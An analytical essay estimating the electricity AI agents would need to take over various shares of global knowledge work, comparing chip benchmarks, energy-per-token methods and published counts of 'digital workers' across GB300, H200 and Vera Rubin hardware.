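*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much energy an agent uses when it has a server to itself. The agent worked through 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, one at a time. Its model, Qwen3.8-27B, has 27 billion weights and ran on a server with two RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell chips. The server drew 1,406 watts on average, and a task used about 2,989 kilojoules, or 0.83 kilowatt-hours. At that power, a typical task lasted about 35 minutes and produced some 51,000 tokens of output.

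That comes to 58.4 joules per output token for the whole server. When the researchers sent the same server a steady stream of ordinary chat requests, the figure fell to 0.92 joules at full load, 63 times less. A third test, which ran mathematics problems one at a time with short contexts and no tools, used 29.8 joules per token. Handling one request at a time instead of many therefore accounts for a factor of 32, and the agent's long contexts and tool calls account for the remaining factor of two.

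Batching explains most of the factor of 32, though perhaps not all of it. The server worked on up to about 20 chat requests at once, so splitting its power among them can account for a factor of 20. Luo and colleagues do not explain the other factor of 1.6. They list idle time during tool calls among the causes of the 63-fold gap, but the chips' average power implies that they were idle for only a few percent of the time. Together, the two chips averaged 785 watts, compared with about 800 while the model ran and about 150 during tool calls. The growing context, which slows both prefill and decode, is a more likely reason for the last factor of two.

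Another experiment with the same benchmark supports the same conclusion. In *KAIROS*, Yuan, Chowdhury and Talati (2026) ran an average of 17 agents at once on a single H100 with Qwen3-Coder-30B, and new agents arrived at a rate of 0.08 per second. In a steady state the chip finishes tasks as fast as they arrive, so even at its maximum of 700 watts it used at most 700 / 0.08 = 8,750 joules per task. Luo and colleagues' chips used about 1,670 kilojoules per task, roughly 190 times as much. Sharing a chip among 17 agents can explain a factor of 17. The models account for much of the rest, since Qwen3-Coder-30B uses only about 3 billion of its weights for any one token while Qwen3.8-27B uses all 27 billion. A fair comparison would also need the share of tasks that each model solved.

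A measurement of one agent on its own server is a poor guide to what a large provider needs. It does reflect what a company or person needs to run a private agent on local hardware. Such users would have to keep many agents busy at once to approach the efficiency of a big data center.

### From chip power to facility power

Artificial Analysis counts only the power of the AI chips and their memory, leaving out ordinary processors, networking and cooling. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, the AI chips used between 55% and 59% of the server's energy, whether the work was coding, mathematics or chat, so server power was 1.7 to 1.8 times chip power. Ordinary processors used almost a quarter of the server's energy. They drew about as much power when the server was answering chat requests as when the agent was running commands, so the agent's tools added little.

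For the building's share, Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, assume that a data center draws between 1.05 and 1.40 times the power of the equipment inside it. Combining the ranges gives

overhead factor = (1.7 to 1.8) × (1.05 to 1.40) ≈ 1.8 to 2.5

with a central value of about two. By that measure, an agent in the June benchmark takes about 33 watts of facility power on a GB300 rack and about 770 on H200s.

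The factor is less certain for large racks than for the server that Luo and colleagues tested, which pairs two AI chips with two powerful ordinary processors. Such processors probably account for a smaller share of the total in large racks, which would put the factor below two. But a provider also needs spare machines, a network between servers and enough capacity for busy hours, all of which raise the total. Garland and Heneghan add 10% for networking, 10% for spare capacity and 8% for uneven demand, multiplying the total by 1.31. They take these values from earlier work and treat the last two as illustrative assumptions.

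Data center operators also have to decide how much power to reserve for each chip. The GB300s in the benchmark drew about 940 watts each, against a rated maximum of 1,400. An operator who reserves the full rating will fit a third fewer agents into the same megawatt than the benchmark figure implies. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* advertises power-management software that lets operators install up to 40% more chips within the same power limit.

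A chip's power can be reduced somewhat with little loss of speed, because decode is limited more by memory than by arithmetic. In the mathematics test, limiting each chip to 400 watts instead of 600 did not slow it, but at 300 watts its speed fell to a third. In the *KAIROS* experiments, lowering the chip's clock speed from 1,680 to 900 megahertz saved about 30% of the energy with little effect on speed. At clock speeds below 900 megahertz, agents took longer to finish, and their caches accumulated until they no longer fit in memory. The chip then had to process old text again, and energy use rose sharply.

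### Closed models and figures for chat queries

Outsiders can run these tests only on open models, so the power needed by the leading closed models has to be estimated. SemiAnalysis uses Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, as a stand-in because it believes Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models are of similar size. Kimi K3 is 1.75 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro and too large for a single server of eight B200 chips. Garland and Heneghan instead simulate four open designs, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, and count each equally.

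Size alone may not make a model much slower at generating text. In the earlier example with 4,000 agents on a rack, caches make up nearly nine tenths of what the chips read from memory, so doubling the weights would slow each agent by only about a tenth. With 1,000 agents, the same change would slow them by a quarter. The size of the cache per token, which depends on the model's design, matters more at high load. Prefill is limited by arithmetic, so a model that uses twice as many weights per token needs about twice the chip time for the same new text. Closed models may also reason at greater length, but their developers can spend months tuning software for one model on one type of chip, and they may store caches more compactly.

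A closed frontier model on Blackwell racks plausibly takes 30 to 300 watts of facility power per running agent. The low end is the benchmark figure with overhead included. The high end assumes contexts 4.4 times as long and a model that needs twice as much chip time for the same context. Higher speeds or older chips would increase the power further.

Companies publish energy figures for chat more often than for agents. Garland and Heneghan list 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, according to OpenAI's chief executive, and 0.24 for Google's median Gemini text prompt. An agent that draws 33 watts for eight hours uses about 260 watt-hours, about the same as 800 to 1,100 such queries.

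Multiplying the median energy per prompt by the number of prompts would miss most of the energy agents use, because the total depends on the mean, which a few very large requests pull up. In Garland and Heneghan's model, the 10% of requests that use the most energy account for about 60% of the total. A single prompt can also set off many model calls that the user never sees. For a typical Australian university, they calculate that this method understates electricity use by a factor of 3.4 at present, and by a factor of about 15 in their 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents. Both results depend on assumed mixes of tasks, so the direction of the error is better established than its size.

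### Newer chips and the Inference Performance Index

NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, should lower the power per agent again, but estimates of the gain vary widely. On AgentX sessions with DeepSeek V4 Pro, NVIDIA measured up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt, a result that SemiAnalysis had yet to review. The cloud provider CoreWeave measured 10 times the throughput of Blackwell racks with an older model, DeepSeek R1. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports a gain of 5.4 times over the GB200 with the same model, based on early engineering samples.

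Much of the spread probably comes from the speed at which each test compares the chips. NVIDIA's factor of 30 applies at 160 tokens a second per user. An older system can serve few agents at that speed, so a modest hardware improvement produces a large ratio. Under the formula for sharing a server, doubling the memory speed of the GB200 rack in the example would let it serve 2.1 times as many agents at 30 tokens a second, 2.9 times as many at 160 and 8.6 times as many at 300, which is close to the original rack's top speed. The gain from Vera Rubin for agents at moderate speeds is therefore likely to be closer to 5 than to 30. A fivefold gain would cut the 16 chip watts of the June benchmark to about 3.

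Counting chips in H100-equivalents leaves out most of these gains. NVIDIA rates a GB300 chip at about 2.5 times the H200's speed in 8-bit operations, but in AgentPerf it served 41 times as many agents. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents Epoch AI's alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as their arithmetic speed. The links let many chips work as one system, so a large model's weights take up a small part of the shared memory.

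Li combined the index with data on chip sales to calculate the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity over the year to mid-2026. Over the same year, 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. If both started at 100 units, new chips added 360 units of agent capacity and 160 units of 8-bit capacity. Each new unit of 8-bit capacity could therefore run 360 / 160 = 2.25 times as many agents as an average older one.

The improvement is much smaller than the AgentPerf gap between the GB300 and the H200, which is about 16-fold per unit of 8-bit capacity. One likely reason is that the older stock already included many Blackwell chips. The new stock also includes chips from other makers, which may not have improved as much. A March 2026 estimate by Epoch AI supports the explanation that the gain comes mostly from memory. It put the growth in the combined memory speed of all AI chips shipped since 2022 at 4.1-fold per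 year, much closer to the growth in agent capacity than to the growth in arithmetic capacity.

Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow. Part of the gain came from adding Blackwell racks to a stock that still held many Hopper chips, and that part will shrink as racks make up more of the stock. Until then, the power an average agent takes will depend heavily on which chips its provider owns. At the June benchmark's rates, a provider with half its chip power in GB300 racks and half in H200s would serve about 32,000 agents per megawatt, 96% of them on the racks.

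## Working out the power needed for a given share of knowledge work

Most forecasts of AI's energy use start from supply, such as data-center growth or expected chip deployment, according to *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post by someone with a background in engineering and energy. The running-agent route and the token route start from the work instead, so both need the number of workers and the share of their work that agents take over.

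### The workforce and the share agents could take

A billion knowledge workers is a round figure between two counts that define the group differently. Forrester's *The Global Information Worker Population Swells To 1.25 Billion In 2018* includes anyone who uses a smartphone, PC or tablet for work for at least an hour a day. Forrester counted 478 million in 2012, and much of the growth since then probably comes from devices spreading to jobs outside the office. Futurum's *Frontline Workers* counts about 715 million knowledge workers, separately from frontline staff. Using either count instead of a billion would change the results below by less than 30%.

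Agents in a data center can take over only work that needs no physical presence, so the share of work that people can do remotely is a rough ceiling on the share that agents could do. Epoch AI's essay on automating remote work cites the economists Dingel and Neiman, who examined nearly 1,000 US occupations in 2020. They concluded that people could do 37% of jobs, which pay 46% of all wages, entirely from home. Epoch AI then had GPT-4o label every task within those occupations and found that 34% were remote. The five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations.

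The United States has about 160 million workers, of whom 100 million are knowledge workers by Li and Bye's figure. Dingel and Neiman's 37% is about 59 million people, or nearly 60% of the knowledge workers. The 34% of tasks gives a similar number if all tasks take equal time. Giving agents half of knowledge work would therefore be close to giving them all the work Americans can do remotely. Under the stricter test of five remote tasks, the share would be about a fifth if all occupations were the same size. The 100% case is an upper bound, since it includes site visits and other work that someone has to do in person. Agents may also do badly at some tasks that people can do from home.

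### One agent per worker

Suppose that one running agent replaces one worker, matches that worker's speed and quality, and keeps office hours. In the June benchmark by Artificial Analysis, an agent took 16.3 chip watts on a GB300 rack. With an overhead factor of two, a billion workers would need

1 billion × 1 × 16.3 watts × 2 ≈ 33 gigawatts

Doing all knowledge work on H200s, at 385 chip watts per agent, would take 770 gigawatts. Power scales with the share of work, so 10% of knowledge work would take 3.3 gigawatts on GB300s or 77 on H200s, and 50% would take 16 gigawatts on GB300s or 385 on H200s. For comparison, The Decoder reported that all the AI chips in the world needed just over 10 gigawatts in January 2026.

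A person who works 250 eight-hour days works 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 23%. Each gigawatt that agents draw only during office hours therefore adds up to 2 terawatt-hours a year. On that schedule, the GB300 case uses 65 terawatt-hours a year and the H200 case uses 1,540. The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. If companies also ran the same agents at night and on weekends, the agents would work more than four times as many hours, and the totals would rise to about 285 terawatt-hours for the GB300 case and 6,700 for the H200 case.

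Agents would need less peak power if some of their work could wait. Doing all the work in office hours would take 33 gigawatts of GB300s, while spreading it evenly over the year would take 7.4. If only half could wait, the other half would still need 16 gigawatts during the day, and the same chips could easily do the deferred half on nights and weekends. Each 10% of the work that can wait lowers the peak by 3.3 gigawatts, until about 77% can wait and the chips are busy all the time.

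It is unclear how much of the work can wait. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* cites a finding by Anthropic that 97% of the use of its programming interface now follows patterns of automation, in which people hand over whole tasks. They don't wait for each step of such a task, but they may still want the result within the hour. Time zones would lower the peak even for work that can't wait. If the world's workers fell into three equal groups whose office hours never overlapped, and providers sent work wherever chips were free, the peak would drop to 11 gigawatts without any delay. Actual office hours overlap, so the saving would be smaller.

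Providers also keep spare chips for busy moments. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that commercial cloud services therefore use only 50% of their capacity, so 33 gigawatts of working chips would require 65 gigawatts of installed chips. Idle chips drew a little under a fifth of their working power in tests by Luo and colleagues. If GB300 racks idled at the same fraction outside office hours, they would add about 40 terawatt-hours a year to the 65 terawatt-hours they use for work. A provider would more likely use the racks for training or other customers during those hours.

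### Changing one input at a time

The table starts from the GB300 result for all billion workers and changes one input in each row.

| Input | Change from the baseline | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One agent per worker, GB300, short contexts | 33 |
| Agents running per worker | 0.24, working nonstop | 8 |
| | 3 | 98 |
| | 10 | 330 |
| Speed | From 40 to 120 tokens a second | 43 |
| | From 40 to 290 tokens a second | 180 |
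| Context | From 27,000 to 119,000 tokens | 140 |
| Chip generation | Vera Rubin, at five times the GB300's efficiency | 7 |
| | H200 | 770 |
| Model | Twice the chip time for the same work | 65 |
| | Today's top models, from Li and Bye | 370–1,900 |
| Failed attempts | Half of attempts succeed | 80 |
| | A quarter of attempts succeed | 175 |
| Workforce | 715 million to 1.25 billion | 23–41 |
| Overhead factor | 1.8 to 2.5 | 29–41 |

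*Agents per worker.* An agent working at the benchmark pace uses about 39 million tokens in eight hours, so the 10 to 30 million tokens of a workday-equivalent would take between a quarter and three quarters of an agent. Three agents per worker would use 117 million tokens per workday-equivalent. Ten would use 390 million, which is more than SemiAnalysis uses per employee, so ten agents per worker is an extreme case for replacing existing work.

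Agents may also do work that nobody now pays for, which estimates based on shares of the workforce don't count. Epoch AI's essay describes an economy with tens of billions of digital workers in data centers. Every ten billion of them would need about 330 gigawatts at the baseline rate.

*Speed.* The power needed for a given amount of text depends on the chips' total output. In the earlier GB200 rack example, tripling each agent's speed from 40 to 120 tokens a second cuts the rack's total output by a quarter, so the same work takes a third more power. At 290 tokens a second, it takes 5.5 times as much.

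*Model.* Li and Bye projected how many chips manufacturers could build from 2025 through 2027, based on expected shipments of the fast memory the chips need. Running nonstop on that hardware, DeepSeek V4 Pro agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers, but agents using today's most capable models would work as many as only 140 to 700 million. Each of those agents would therefore need 11 to 57 times as much hardware as a DeepSeek agent and draw 370 to 1,900 watts of facility power, which is above the earlier range of 30 to 300 watts.

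Model size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Kimi K3, the stand-in for Anthropic's largest models, has only 1.75 times as many weights as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Longer contexts and higher speeds probably explain more of it. No developer of a closed model has published how many agents it serves per chip, so neither range can be ruled out.

*Failed attempts.* The table scales power by the ratios in the earlier illustration, where each accepted result took about 2.5 times as many tokens at a 50% success rate, and 5.4 times as many at 25%, as when every attempt succeeded. Failures increase power by raising the number of agents needed per worker, so applying these ratios to an estimate that already allows for several agents per worker would count retries twice.

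Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch AI's own operations. No model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so the 50% and 100% cases assume better agents than those of 2026.

### The token route as a cross-check

A workday of 20 million tokens, the middle of the 10 to 30 million range, would contain 18.95 million cached tokens, 0.98 million tokens of fresh input and 0.07 million of output. This assumes the mix that Vartziotis and colleagues recorded. Nearly all the fresh input is cache writes, which are new text that the model processes and then stores.

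Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated the energy for each kind. The starting point was an Epoch AI estimate that a query to GPT-4o with about 100,000 tokens of input and 530 of output takes 40 watt-hours. Couch assumed that the energy per token is proportional to Anthropic's prices, under which an output token costs five times as much as an input token. Solving for the two rates gives 390 watt-hours per million input tokens and 1,950 per million output tokens. Cached tokens, at a tenth of the input price, come to 39, and cache writes, at a 25% premium, to about 490. One workday then takes

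18.95 × 39 + 0.98 × 490 + 0.07 × 1,950 ≈ 1,360 watt-hours

Couch calls the pricing assumption "pretty silly", because prices reflect business strategy as well as energy. Still, the result fits Couch's own records, which show a median of about 1,300 watt-hours a day for running two or three coding agents at a time for a few hours. Couch also multiplied the energy per dollar of token spending by Anthropic's annual revenue of about $10 billion, which gave 85 megawatts for inference. Josh You of Epoch AI had estimated that Anthropic used more than 80 megawatts. Because that estimate is a minimum, the agreement is weak evidence that Couch's rates are not far too high.

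These rates already include the power used by the rest of the data center. They follow the method in Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, which assigns each H100 a peak of 1,500 watts, more than twice the chip's own maximum, and assumes an average draw of 70% of that peak. At these rates, agents doing the work of a billion workers would use 340 terawatt-hours a year. If they did all the work in office hours, they would draw an average of 170 gigawatts during those hours.

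The model by Vartziotis and colleagues gives a higher figure of about 250 kilowatt-hours for the engineer's ten weeks of work, or 5 kilowatt-hours per 20 million tokens. For a billion workers, that is about 1,260 terawatt-hours a year. They took the model's energy values from tests on a Hopper chip and fitted its memory factors to open models of 8 to 72 billion weights. For requests of 500 input and 500 output tokens, its estimates came within 5% to 27% of the energy those open models used. The contexts in the engineer's logs are hundreds of times longer, and nobody has checked the energy model against a power meter at that length. It also leaves out the energy used by idle servers and by storing caches between requests.

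The benchmark's energy per token gives a third estimate. With the overhead factor of two, a workday of 20 million tokens takes 3.2 kilowatt-hours on H200s and 0.13 on GB300s. The H200 figure is between Couch's estimate of 1.4 and the estimate of 5 from Vartziotis and colleagues. All three estimates are for Hopper chips or close relatives, so they support the energy per token used in the 770-gigawatt case to within a factor of about two.

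It offers no such support for the 33-gigawatt case, because neither estimate is for a Blackwell rack running a model with compact caches. The best independent evidence for that case is the test by Quilici and colleagues, which works out to about 21 watts of chip power per session on B300s.

The two routes also differ by a factor of two on the same chips. On GB300s, the running-agent route gives 65 terawatt-hours and the token route gives 33, because one agent per worker would process 39 million tokens a day, while the token route is based on only 20 million. Longer contexts widen the gap. With contexts of 119,000 tokens, an agent takes about 70 chip watts instead of 16, but it also processes about 170 million tokens in eight hours, so its energy per token barely changes. It would be right to count one such agent per worker only if most of its extra speed were wasted.

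### What happens when cached tokens get the wrong energy

Cached input makes up 95% of the tokens, so an error in its estimated energy use carries over almost fully into the total. The table applies Couch's rates to the same 20 million tokens under four treatments.

| Treatment of cached tokens | Watt-hours per workday | Terawatt-hours a year for a billion workers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 620 | 155 |
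| A tenth of fresh input | 1,360 | 340 |
| Same as fresh input | 8,010 | 2,000 |
| Same as output, along with every other token | 39,000 | 9,750 |

The last row multiplies the energy of an output token by the total token count. By that calculation, agents would use nearly a third of the world's electricity.

Vartziotis and colleagues found that energy estimates can be too low or too high depending on how they treat cached tokens. For a typical request in their logs, with 804 tokens of fresh input, 153,355 cached and 389 of output, their model gives 11.5 watt-hours. Ignoring the cached tokens lowers that to 0.66, and treating them as fresh input raises it to 30.1. Over the ten weeks, ignoring them cuts the estimate from about 250 kilowatt-hours to 37. EcoLogits, a calculator that bases chip energy on output tokens alone, gives about 10 kilowatt-hours.

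A fixed energy per cached token is a simplification. The chips read the stored context again for every token they write, so the energy for reading depends on the length of the context multiplied by the length of the output. In the typical request, the agent writes 389 tokens with a context of about 154,000 tokens, so the chips read about 60 million stored positions. If the agent wrote half as much, the reading would take about half the energy, but the number of cached tokens billed would stay the same. Agents that reason at length over long contexts therefore use more energy than Couch's rates imply, and agents that mostly issue short commands use less.

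### Results

Each cell below gives power during office hours in gigawatts, then electricity use per year in terawatt-hours. The running-agent rows assume one agent per worker, and the token rows assume 20 million tokens per workday.

| Case | 10% of knowledge work | 50% | 100% | 100% as a share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on GB300, short contexts | 3.3 / 6.5 | 16 / 33 | 33 / 65 | 0.2% |
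| Agents on GB300, long contexts | 14 / 28 | 70 / 140 | 140 / 280 | 0.9% |
| Agents on H200, short contexts | 77 / 154 | 385 / 770 | 770 / 1,540 | 5% |
| Tokens, GB300 benchmark energy | 1.7 / 3.3 | 8 / 17 | 17 / 33 | 0.1% |
| Tokens, Couch's rates | 17 / 34 | 85 / 170 | 170 / 340 | 1.1% |
| Tokens, Vartziotis and colleagues' model | 63 / 126 | 315 / 630 | 630 / 1,260 | 4% |

The power estimate depends most on chip watts per agent and the number of agents running per worker or, in the token-based calculation, on energy per token and tokens per workday-equivalent. For the same model, chip watts per agent range from about 3 on Vera Rubin to 385 on H200s, and could be higher for the top closed models. The number of agents per worker could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to several. Workforce size and the overhead factor each change the result by less than a factor of two.

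## How published estimates compare and why they differ

The calculations so far start with an amount of work and estimate the power it needs. Most analysts instead start with a stock of chips and estimate how many people it could replace. Their estimates range from about 100,000 workers to 8 billion, but they can't be compared directly because they cover different chips, years and models. Dividing the energy a stock of chips uses by the work it could do gives the energy per workday-equivalent, regardless of the size of the stock. Based on the earlier benchmark figures, 20 million tokens of work by an open model take 0.13 kilowatt-hours of facility energy on GB300s and 3.2 on H200s.

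### OpenAI's seven million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million digital workers, each matching one person on the tasks AI could already do. It divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models process in a day by the number needed to do one person's work for a day.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token count in two ways. The first starts from OpenAI's hardware, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, of which it used 44%, or 480,000, to run models. If those chips reach 5% to 30% of their rated speed, they perform about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably uses 50 to 300 billion weights for each token, at two operations per weight, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second starts from ChatGPT's usage, around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, those messages total 16 trillion tokens,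 and outside developers' software adds a quarter as many, which brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 tokens per worker, an estimate based on human thinking speed, gives 80 million workers. The estimate based on METR's tasks, 0.8 to 8 million tokens per worker, gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI mixed the two approaches to get its median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

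The hardware calculation treats every token as if the chips processed it from scratch, which suits short chats better than long agent sessions. Suppose a workday takes 20 million tokens, of which about 1.05 million are new input or output and the rest are cached. Chips that can process 19 trillion new tokens a day would cover 950,000 workers if cached tokens took as much computing as new ones, and 18 million if they took none. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million falls between the two, so it is still fairly plausible even though it is based on far fewer tokens per workday than appear in agents' logs.

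OpenAI's reported capacity works out to about 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 480,000 H100-equivalents draw 0.53 gigawatts and use 12.7 gigawatt-hours a day, or 1.8 kilowatt-hours for each of 7 million workers.

### The world's chips in 2024 and 2026

Milkweed (2025) made a cruder calculation for the whole world. In METR's tests, AI models did work that took people about 13 hours for $80, or roughly $6 per human hour. That was about half the price of renting an H100 from Amazon for an hour, so Milkweed assumed that half an hour of H100 time could replace an hour of expert labor. On that assumption, the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents that NVIDIA's customers had at the end of 2024 could do 8 million hours of human work every hour, about 1% of what a billion knowledge workers could do.

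The 1% compares an hour of chip time with an hour of human time, but the chips can run all week. Running nonstop, the same chips could match the hours of 34 million full-time workers, or 3.4% instead of 1%. The estimate has two other weaknesses. The $6 includes the model provider's profit, so the chips probably did the work in less than half an hour, which would make the estimate too low. But Amazon's price was high, which makes the estimate too high. A provider renting an H100 for $3 an hour would get two hours of chip time for $6, and by the same reasoning the world's chips would support a quarter as many workers.

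At half an H100-hour per hour of labor, a workday-equivalent takes four H100-hours, or about 4.4 kilowatt-hours.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates 6.8 million agents, nearly the same number as Epoch AI's, but for all the AI chips in the world in early 2026. It starts from 6 million H200-equivalents and assigns 60% of them to running models. Each eight-chip server averages 1,500 tokens a second, half its peak of 3,000. If each agent writes 100 tokens a second, a server supports 15 agents, and the 450,000 servers support 6.8 million.

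The same article includes two other estimates as checks. About 10 gigawatts for running language models would support 15.4 million agents at 650 watts of facility power each. AI companies' combined revenue of about $90 billion a year would pay for 5 to 9 million agents using leading models, or 310 million using DeepSeek V3.2, which is not capable enough according to the article.

The 650-watt estimate is close to the result Artificial Analysis got on the same generation of chips, about 770 watts per agent on H200s, including overhead. It is about 20 times the 33 watts per agent that the same benchmark measured on GB300s, which are Blackwell chips. The estimate therefore describes the older chips reasonably well but would be far too high for a provider with mostly Blackwell racks.

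The article's treatment of tokens is less convincing. Its agent writes 100 tokens a second for eight hours, which produces 2.9 million output tokens, about 40 times the output in a 20-million-token workday. The article also treats input as free, although input made up almost nine-tenths of the cost of the developers' sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded. The two errors partly cancel. At $25 per million output tokens, the article's agent costs $72 a day, while 20 million tokens at the blended price of $0.99 per million cost about $20. At $20 a day, $90 billion would pay for 18 million workers instead of 5 million.

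Ignoring the computing power needed to process input also hides how much the result depends on context length. At 100 tokens a second per agent, Epoch AI's estimate for the GB200 and GB300 chips of late 2025 comes to 200 million agents with short inputs, but only 5 million with long, uncached ones. The number for real agents with long contexts would fall between the two.

For code and documents, the article assumes that an agent produces 10 to 100 times as much as a person working the same hours without AI, so the 6.8 million agents could match 68 to 680 million people. It assumes no advantage for work that requires clicking through ordinary office software. On OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 72.7% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people. But agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, and late steps could take three times as long as early ones.

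Both authors project rapid growth. Milkweed expected inference costs to keep falling at least tenfold a year, which would take the 1% of 2025 to 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027. The cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen that fast, by a factor of 13 a year since 2023 according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. But much of that fall comes from smaller models catching up with older large ones, which doesn't help companies that always want the best model. The capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew more slowly. Li found 4.6-fold growth, which already includes both more chips and better ones.

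The 2026 article projects 1.4 billion digital employees in 2030 and 72 billion in 2035. In its table, the number of chips grows 60-fold by 2035 and model efficiency grows 52-fold. Together, these increases would raise the number of agents from 6.8 million to about 21 billion. The projected rise in utilization from 50% to over 80% would bring that to about 34 billion. This is about half of the projected 72 billion, and the article doesn't explain the difference.

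### Counting agents from memory shipments

Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, which Li and Bye summarize, mostly covers chips that did not exist when the other estimates were published. Epoch converts projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside an AI chip's processor, into a number of GB300-equivalent chips and multiplies that by the number of agents each chip can run.

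Memory is a sensible place to start because AI chip makers already buy nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90% of the world's supply by value in 2025. They also took over 90% of the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor, but only about 12% of advanced logic chips. They can get more logic chips by outbidding makers of phones and PCs, but there is almost no one to outbid for high-bandwidth memory.

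Memory also limits how many agents a finished chip can serve. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes chips that use little of either their arithmetic speed or their memory speed because their memory is already full.

Packaging may limit chip production even more than memory does. *How Many Digital Employees* estimates that half of the world's packaging capacity is enough for about 40 million chips, while half of its memory is enough for about 80 million. If packaging is that limited, a count based on memory alone will be about twice as high as it should be.

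The next step, converting to GB300-equivalents, can go wrong for chips that differ a lot from the GB300. An H200 has about half as much memory as a GB300, but in the AgentPerf benchmark it served only a forty-first as many agents. Counting it as half a GB300 because of its memory would overstate its contribution about twentyfold. The same method will understate the contribution of Vera Rubin chips, which should serve several times as many agents as a GB300. Li's Inference Performance Index should give better conversion rates than memory capacity.

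Even past shipments of memory are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates them from chip sales. NVIDIA's H200 has 76% more memory than the H100, but sales figures for the Hopper generation don't separate the two, so Epoch AI estimates the H200's share by fitting a curve to six data points, one of which is a total of about 2 million H200s. The resulting error should shrink as Hopper chips become a smaller part of the total.

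Li and Bye estimate about 1.9 billion agents running at once for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each chip serves 57.5 agents, as in AgentPerf, that takes about 33 million GB300s. A GB300 has about 2.5 times the H100's arithmetic speed, so this equals about 83 million H100s. That number is plausible because the world had 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and would have about 100 million by January 2028 if the stock grew 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026.

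Epoch AI estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run concurrently on today's most capable models. On 33 million chips, that is one to five agents per chip, compared with 57.5 for DeepSeek. The older estimate of 15 agents on eight H200s, or about two per chip, falls within that range, even though the GB300 is a much better chip than the H200. Either the leading models take much more computing power to run than the 2026 article assumed, or Epoch AI's range is conservative.

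The range is wide because outsiders cannot run serving benchmarks on closed models. Epoch AI lists agent-hour costs as an input alongside memory supply and serving benchmarks, and the costs presumably stand in for the missing benchmarks. If they come from the prices providers charge, they include the providers' profit. A provider with a 70% gross margin spends only 30 cents of each dollar of revenue on running the model, so treating the full price as cost would understate the number of agents by a factor of more than three.

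Li and Bye's summary calculates that if 20% of the chips served paying customers at current prices, revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. A fifth of 33 to 171 million agents, running nonstop, would work 58 to 300 billion hours a year. Dividing revenue by hours gives a cost of $9 to $92 per agent-hour, depending on which ends of the two ranges belong together. At the pace Zhu and colleagues recorded, about 19 million tokens an hour, an agent-hour would cost about $19 at the blended price for Claude Opus 4.7, near the low end of that range.

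The headline count uses all the chips shipped in three years, leaving none for training or experiments. With only the 20% that Li and Bye use for revenue, the 140 to 700 million full-time workers fall to 28 to 140 million, and the 8 billion for DeepSeek fall to 1.6 billion. The count also assumes that every chip has a data center to run in, though Li and Bye warn that construction may delay some of them. The 1.9 billion figure combines a central assumption about hardware with an optimistic one about models, which is why Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls nearly 2 billion an upper bound.

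The chips shipped through 2027 could match 14% to 70% of the hours worked by a billion knowledge workers if they ran today's top models, or 800% if they ran DeepSeek. Milkweed's extrapolation for 2027 is 100%, which falls between these estimates.

The frontier range comes to 3 to 15 kilowatt-hours per workday, using the earlier conversion of 370 to 1,900 watts of facility power per agent. The DeepSeek case comes to 0.26 kilowatt-hours.

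### Working back from token prices

The engineer who argued that most AI energy forecasts start from supply also built a model, in 2026, that starts from token prices. Token use and price enter as wide ranges, and a simulation draws from them hundreds of times. At the central values, the calculation for one workday-equivalent is:

12 million tokens × $1.40 per million = $16.80 paid for tokens

$16.80 × 60% = $10.08 spent on running the model

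$10.08 × 12% = $1.21 spent on electricity

$1.21 / $0.06 per kilowatt-hour ≈ 20 kilowatt-hours

For a billion workers and 250 workdays a year, that comes to about 5,000 terawatt-hours a year, a sixth of the world's electricity. If agents did as much work as all human workers, not just knowledge workers, the model gives about 20,000 terawatt-hours.

The first version's estimate was much higher. It assumed that an agent would use about 140 million tokens per workday at about $5 per million tokens, or $700 a day. With the other inputs at their current values, these assumptions give 840 kilowatt-hours per workday and 210,000 terawatt-hours a year for a billion workers, nearly seven times the world's electricity generation. Each agent would draw 105 kilowatts for eight hours, most of the power of a rack of 72 GB300s. A reader then pointed to SemiAnalysis's data on its own analyst tasks, and the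 author cut the central assumptions to about 10 million tokens per workday and $1 per million tokens. The averages of the revised ranges are somewhat higher, at 12 million tokens and $1.40, because both ranges extend further above the central value than below it.

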